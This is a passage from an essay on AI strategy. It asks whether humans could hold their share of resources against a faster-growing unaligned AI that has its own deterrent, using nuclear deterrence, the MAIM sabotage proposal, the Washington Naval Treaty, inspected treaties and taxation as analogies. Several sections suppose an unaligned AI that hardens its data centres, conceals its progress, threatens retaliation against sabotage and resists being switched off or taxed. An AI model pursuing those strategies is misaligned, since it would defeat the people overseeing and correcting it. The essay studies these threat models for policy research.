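China's rise is a better test. The American economy was about four times the size of China's in 1980 and about 1.7 times the size in 2001, which means China's grew about four percentage points a year faster over those two decades. The United States traded with China throughout, and American companies helped build its industry. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy has since overtaken America's, and the two countries have not gone to war over that period.

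The exact shares depend on how economists compare prices across countries. Maddison and Harry Wu later put China's output at 73% of America's in 2003, but Dikhanov and Swanson challenge the adjustments behind that figure in *Maddison and Wu*. *Maddison‐style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2025) examines the biases from different price benchmarks. These disagreements affect estimates of how far China had caught up by a given date, but China was clearly growing much faster than America.

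Russia is the best evidence that deterrence can depend on the absolute size of a country's forces. Output in the former Soviet republics fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 1998. By then the American economy was about 11 times the size of Russia's, but Russia had kept its nuclear weapons and no country could safely attack it. China is another example, since it had only a few hundred warheads for most of its rise, while the United States had thousands. But China has enlarged its arsenal quickly in recent years, which suggests that its leaders do not expect a small one to be enough forever.

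The Soviet collapse also shows that a deterrent may protect little besides territory. The Soviet Union lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then its own republics without a foreign invasion. Its weapons could not prevent this loss of influence, which came mostly from economic and political failure. An aligned side in a standoff could be in a similar position if its allies and trading partners gradually came to depend on its rival.

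The nuclear record fits the claim that deterrence can keep the peace while shares change, but those changes were small compared with the ones imagined for AI. In the 21 years up to 2001, the ratio of China's economy to America's grew by a factor of 2.3. If an unaligned AI went from 1% of resources to half, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's would grow by a factor of 99. This shift might also happen much faster, leaving less time for the small concessions that make a gradual shift bearable.

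The United States and its rivals also had similar things to lose. Their leaders lived in cities that the other side could destroy, and each side could judge fairly well what the other would find unacceptable. Americans could expect to remain rich and govern themselves even if China's economy became larger than theirs. People who expected an unaligned AI to take nearly all of the future's resources would have much more to gain from stopping it and might accept a much larger risk of war.

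There have also been too few nuclear rivalries to show that the risk of war is low enough for a standoff to last centuries. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 47% chance of getting through 75 years without one.

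## Whether shares can be held steady

The slower side would have less reason to start a war if it could protect its share in some other way. Under stable deterrence, the method has to work without an attack, and the faster side has to either agree to it or be unable to prevent it.

### Threatening a rival's growth

Deterrence normally protects what a side already has, but a side could also threaten to damage a rival that develops too fast. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a version of this for states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state expects this, so none makes the bid.

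The bid Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind is a project to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled such a system alone might be able to build weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have a motive to interfere whether or not they expect the state to keep control. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals also have the means, from covert interference to physical damage. To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let one another see what those data centres are used for.

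Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states would behave this way. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can usually see it coming, tell who launched it and hit back. But a state watching a rival's AI project may not know how capable the system is or whether the rival has hidden more computers elsewhere. The rival can also rebuild a wrecked data centre or move the work. Sabotage might also start a war. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 said the country might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a state might rather risk being dominated than carry out its threat of sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could really deny a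 rival its progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM stops a project before it can do harm. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on surviving a first strike, and it can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They also propose that states should not start an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems develops the next generation with no people doing the research. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness about where the line is. For example, the United States has never said exactly how much damage from a cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response,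 yet nobody has brought down its power grid with one.

This is a reasonable reply if the danger is a sudden leap. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article explains that a lead of a few months could become a huge difference in ability if development accelerated. But share can erode without a leap if a rival grows a few percentage points faster each year. The proposed line is also blurry. Anthropic already uses its Fable model to automate much of its research, and a developer could extend such automation gradually until no people were left in the process.

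MAIM also assumes that each side's AI remains vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's largest data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. An unaligned AI in a standoff, by contrast, has enough protected capacity to retaliate after a first strike. It has in effect adopted what Wildeford and Delaney describe as a leading country's alternative to MAIM: hardening its AI projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. A state can also survive losing an AI project, but an AI runs on its data centres, so it might treat even limited sabotage as an attempt to kill it.

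The threat of sabotage could still slow the rival even if no one carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would leave less for research. In the earlier example, the unaligned side adds 25% to its stock of machines each year and loses 5% to wear, so it grows at 20%, while the aligned side grows at 17.5%. If the threat made the unaligned side divert a tenth of its reinvestment to protection, it would add only 22.5% and would also grow at 17.5%. But the aligned side would have to guard against sabotage too, and anything it spent on this would make it grow more slowly than the unaligned side again.

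Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also expects such a regime to be temporary, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If one side grows one percentage point faster, the two take centuries to draw level, so a few years of protection would make little difference. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that the regime could make unaligned AI more likely. States would want AI systems that strongly favour their owners and police their rivals, and this might encourage the systems to seek power.

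### Why gradual growth is harder to deter than an attack

Wildeford and Delaney call the lack of a clear line a "salami slicing problem", because the rival gains a little at a time and no single gain is worth fighting over. Even if the rival grows ten percentage points a year faster, an aligned side that holds 99% of resources loses only about a tenth of a percentage point of share in the first year.

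Suppose the aligned side could permanently end its rival's growth with an attack that had a 10% chance of destroying both sides. If it attacked at once, its expected share would be about 89%, much better than letting its share fall towards zero. But waiting another year would lower its expected share by only a tenth of a percentage point and would give everyone alive a year without that risk. The same reasoning would apply the next year, though the loss would be slightly larger. The aligned side could keep postponing the attack for 46 years, until it held only half of the total, and a rival that foresaw this would not take the threat seriously.

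Announcing a limit in advance, such as a ceiling on the rival's energy use, would make the threat somewhat more believable. If the aligned side ignored one breach, the rival would expect it to ignore the next, so the aligned side would have a reason to respond even to a breach that was trivial in itself. But the rival would have to accept that the limit was serious. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now see training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to shift as officials come to understand what is at stake. They may be right about an open attempt to build superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine a norm that treats growing at 10% instead of 9% as an act of war.

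Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer, a ladder of responses that starts with mild ones, so that a small step needs only a small response. Suppose the aligned side has 99 units of property and its rival has 1, and a ten-point growth gap gives the rival an extra 0.105 units in a year. If each side destroyed that much of the other's property, the ratio between them at the end of the year would be about 98.9 to 1, instead of 89.6 to 1.

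This works because equal losses hurt the smaller side more. Once the two sides are equal in size, the same kind of exchange leaves the aligned side slightly worse off than if it had done nothing. Limited sabotage is therefore most useful to a large majority. That majority would have to repeat the sabotage every year and rely on a heavily armed rival never to retaliate with more force than it had suffered.

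### The Washington Naval Treaty

The two sides could instead agree on a ratio and stop competing over it. The leading naval powers tried this with battleships after the First World War, when the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large new fleets. The treaty they signed in Washington in February 1922 limited their capital ships, the largest warships, in the ratio 5:5:3. The first two columns of figures below come from the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). The last column, from Arms Control Wonk (2012), gives the existing or planned capital ships that each power agreed to give up.

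| | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Aircraft carriers allowed (tons) | Capital ships forgone (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 415,000 |

France and Italy also signed, with a limit of 175,000 tons of capital ships each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the powers agreed not to start building any for ten years, with a few exceptions.

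Japan was the slower side, with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's, so it would have lost a building race. The head of its delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, understood this. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that accepting limits on Japan's fleet would also force the Americans to reduce theirs. Japan got three-fifths of the American allowance, far more than its industry could have achieved in a race. It also won a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the Pacific. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

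The United States accepted these terms largely because it did not want to use its advantage. Voters and Congress had little desire to pay for a huge navy, and the American negotiator, Charles Evans Hughes, believed that Congress would not fund major Pacific bases in peacetime. An unaligned AI that wanted to grow would not need to win over reluctant taxpayers. It might still accept a ratio to avoid a war, but the aligned side could not count on getting terms as good as Japan's.

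Better intelligence also affected the bargain. Japan wanted seven-tenths of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its delegation's telegrams and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. A side with more capable AI could have a similar advantage when negotiating shares.

The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but it let each navy build as many other warships as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The powers were soon competing to build cruisers right up to these limits, as well as submarines. In 1930 they signed another treaty, in London, which extended the limits on fleet size to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

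Designers also exploited the definitions. The treaty excluded fuel and reserve boiler water from a ship's displacement, so the British used the water as torpedo protection whose weight did not count. Ships under 10,000 tons did not count as aircraft carriers, so Japan designed a carrier below that size. Italy built cruisers that were too heavy and misreported their displacement. The treaty required governments to tell one another the size of each new capital ship and carrier but did not provide for inspectors.

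In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington treaty, whose inferior ratio its navy had resented for years. At the talks on a replacement, it demanded parity and walked out when Britain and the United States refused. According to Naval Gazing (2019), this led the remaining powers to abandon limits on total tonnage. The Washington treaty expired at the end of 1936, little more than 13 years after it came into force.

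The treaty limited fleets but not the economies that built them. The United States kept its steelworks and shipyards, and during the Second World War it outbuilt Japan many times over. Similarly, a treaty that limited only the weapons of aligned and unaligned AI might make war less likely, but it would not change the growth gap.

### What a treaty on shares would have to measure

To hold shares steady, a treaty would have to cover the resources that give each side its long-run influence. If it covered computing power, inspectors would have to find the chips, count them and adjust for their speed. Hendrycks and Khoja mention ways to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. In one version, an AI would examine a developer's code and reveal only whether the code complied. The aligned and unaligned sides would each need to be sure that the other had not corrupted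 the AI inspector.

Even an accurate count of chips would not capture algorithmic improvements that let the same chips do more useful work. Suppose the aligned side kept 99% of the computing power and the unaligned side kept 1%, but the unaligned side's algorithms improved ten percentage points a year faster. After about 46 years, the two sides could do equal amounts of useful work, although neither had broken the treaty.

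Energy is a broader measure, because factories, mines and computers all need it, and it is harder to conceal, because nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. But one side could still learn to do more with the same energy. The treaty would also have to cover unclaimed territory and third parties. The Washington treaty dealt with third parties by banning its members from transferring warships to foreign navies and limiting the ships they could build for other countries. It also called for a conference after eight years to consider changes in technology. An economy that doubled every year would grow 256-fold in that time, so a treaty between AI powers would need revising much more often.

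The faster side could keep shares steady by giving part of its gains to the slower side, instead of slowing to the slower side's pace. Suppose the two sides are equal in size and would grow at 5% and 10% a year. If the faster side handed over 2.5% of its wealth each year and the slower side reinvested it, both would grow at 7.5%. Both would be better off than under a treaty that held them to 5%. But if the faster side had only 1% of resources, it would have to hand over 99% of its extra growth to keep the shares fixed, so it would gain almost nothing.

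Whether the faster-growing side would sign an agreement to hold shares steady depends on what it fears. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But their argument concerns two governments that could both suffer from a race. An unaligned AI that expected to win peacefully would have less reason for restraint, unless it thought its rival might otherwise attack.

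Any agreement would also tempt both sides to cheat. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that those who agree to limit AI should publicly commit to punishing cheats by more than they gained. The penalty has to be larger because some cheating goes unnoticed. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the penalty must be more than four times the gain to make cheating a loss on average. In a standoff, neither side could safely impose a penalty by force. Each could only withhold something the other wanted, such as trade or the yearly payments, so the treaty would last only while both sides would lose more from ending it than they would gain by cheating.

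### Taxes and majority rule

A government has more power over its own citizens than a treaty gives one side over the other. Christiano remarks in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a majority could tax people who save more than everyone else. Suppose savers own a tenth of all wealth and grow it at 10% a year, while everyone else's grows at 5%. A yearly tax of 4.5% on the savers' wealth would hold the shares steady if the others received the money and reinvested it. Both groups' wealth would then grow at 5.5%.

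Such a tax works inside a country because taxpayers cannot defeat the state. An unaligned AI with its own deterrent could refuse to pay, and a majority that tried to collect by force would be starting a war. Like switching the AI off, taxing it works only if the majority can enforce its decisions without losing much itself.

The majority could still apply peaceful pressure by taxing or shutting down unaligned systems that ran on computers it controlled, and by charging tariffs on trade with the rival AI. But a tariff cannot raise more than the trade is worth to the rival, because the rival can stop trading. If the rival already made nearly everything it needed, tariffs would raise very little.

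Taxing savers could even speed up the loss of share if the tax fell on the people who save everything. Their savings put a floor under the human share, and a human majority that taxed them to pay for its own consumption would remove it.

### Preventing rivals from arising

Enforcement is much easier before a rival can retaliate. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai noted that if strategy-stealing fails or is too hard to achieve, it would make more sense to try to gain a big enough advantage to prevent any unaligned AI from arising, or to persuade the world's governments to prevent it together.

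Carlsmith considers such restraint mainly as a response to agents whose values give them a competitive advantage, such as the locust-like agents that want only to grow. People could ban creating these agents, or stop them from growing large enough to be a problem. The second approach might require enforcing limits on reproduction, technological progress, military power or the settlement of space.

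He isn't sure that such restraint is possible. The authorities would have to foresee threats from outside and conflicts within their own ranks, and selection can operate at many levels at once. An agent that seeks power to do good may slowly come to want power for its own sake, and a ban on creating power-seeking agents would not prevent this. The authorities would have to keep watching the agents they had approved, including themselves, without forbidding all change.

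Carlsmith also finds the idea frightening. He compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. People who support central control tend to imagine a wise government running it, but they might get a totalitarian one. Even a milder government could be incompetent, or could protect those already in power from competition, as guilds and monopolies have done. A society that stopped experimenting would also find it harder to discover its moral mistakes, and strict enforcement could make those mistakes permanent.

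Carlsmith thinks unrestrained competition could plausibly be terrible, though it might not be as bad as it first seems. Even locusts would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships. If consciousness comes with intelligence, a world of locusts would at least contain conscious beings, and it might remain diverse. Still, he concludes that the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values, despite the dangers.

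How much risk of tyranny people should accept depends on how much they expect to lose without restraint. Suppose value is proportional to share, and successful restraint would preserve 95% of the future's value, while restraint that turned into tyranny would preserve only 10%. If alignment cuts growth by 10%, an aligned side that starts with 99% of resources keeps about 92% by the time its rival has filled the solar system, so restraint is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 96%. If alignment cuts growth by 30%, the aligned side keeps only 14%, and a 5% chance of success is enough. People therefore need a good estimate of the growth gap before they accept strict controls to protect their share.

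People may want some of these controls for other reasons, such as to prevent anyone from creating agents that want others to suffer. Carlsmith also mentions technologies that could let a small group destroy everything. A commenter on his talk gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could start it, people would need some policing everywhere, even if they did not care about shares.

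Even after an unaligned AI has a deterrent, the aligned side can still stop its own members from building more unaligned systems or giving resources to the existing one. This requires the aligned side to control its own territory but not to attack, so it is compatible with the standoff. It would stop people from making the rival larger, though it would not close the growth gap.

### Making aligned AI cheaper

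The aligned side can also try to close the gap by growing faster. Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing less as an assumption than as a goal for researchers to work toward. Reducing the alignment tax is the most direct way to do this, and it doesn't require the rival's consent or inspectors.

Even partly closing the growth gap could matter a great deal. Suppose an unaligned side grows at 20% a year and an aligned side at 15%. The cost of alignment accounts for three percentage points of the gap, and differences in values account for the other two. If the aligned side starts with a 99% share, it has about 32% by the time its rival has grown two-billion-fold. If research removes the whole cost of alignment, the aligned side grows at 18% and still has about 92% at that point.

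The benefit would be smaller if the unaligned side could use the same methods to control its own successors and subordinate systems with fewer resources. The aligned side gains share only if the methods save it more resources than they save its rival.

Better alignment methods would not remove the two points of the gap that come from values. People could narrow this part of the gap by saving more or finding cheaper ways to protect themselves. They could also close it by giving up their scruples, but the larger share would then be worth less to them.
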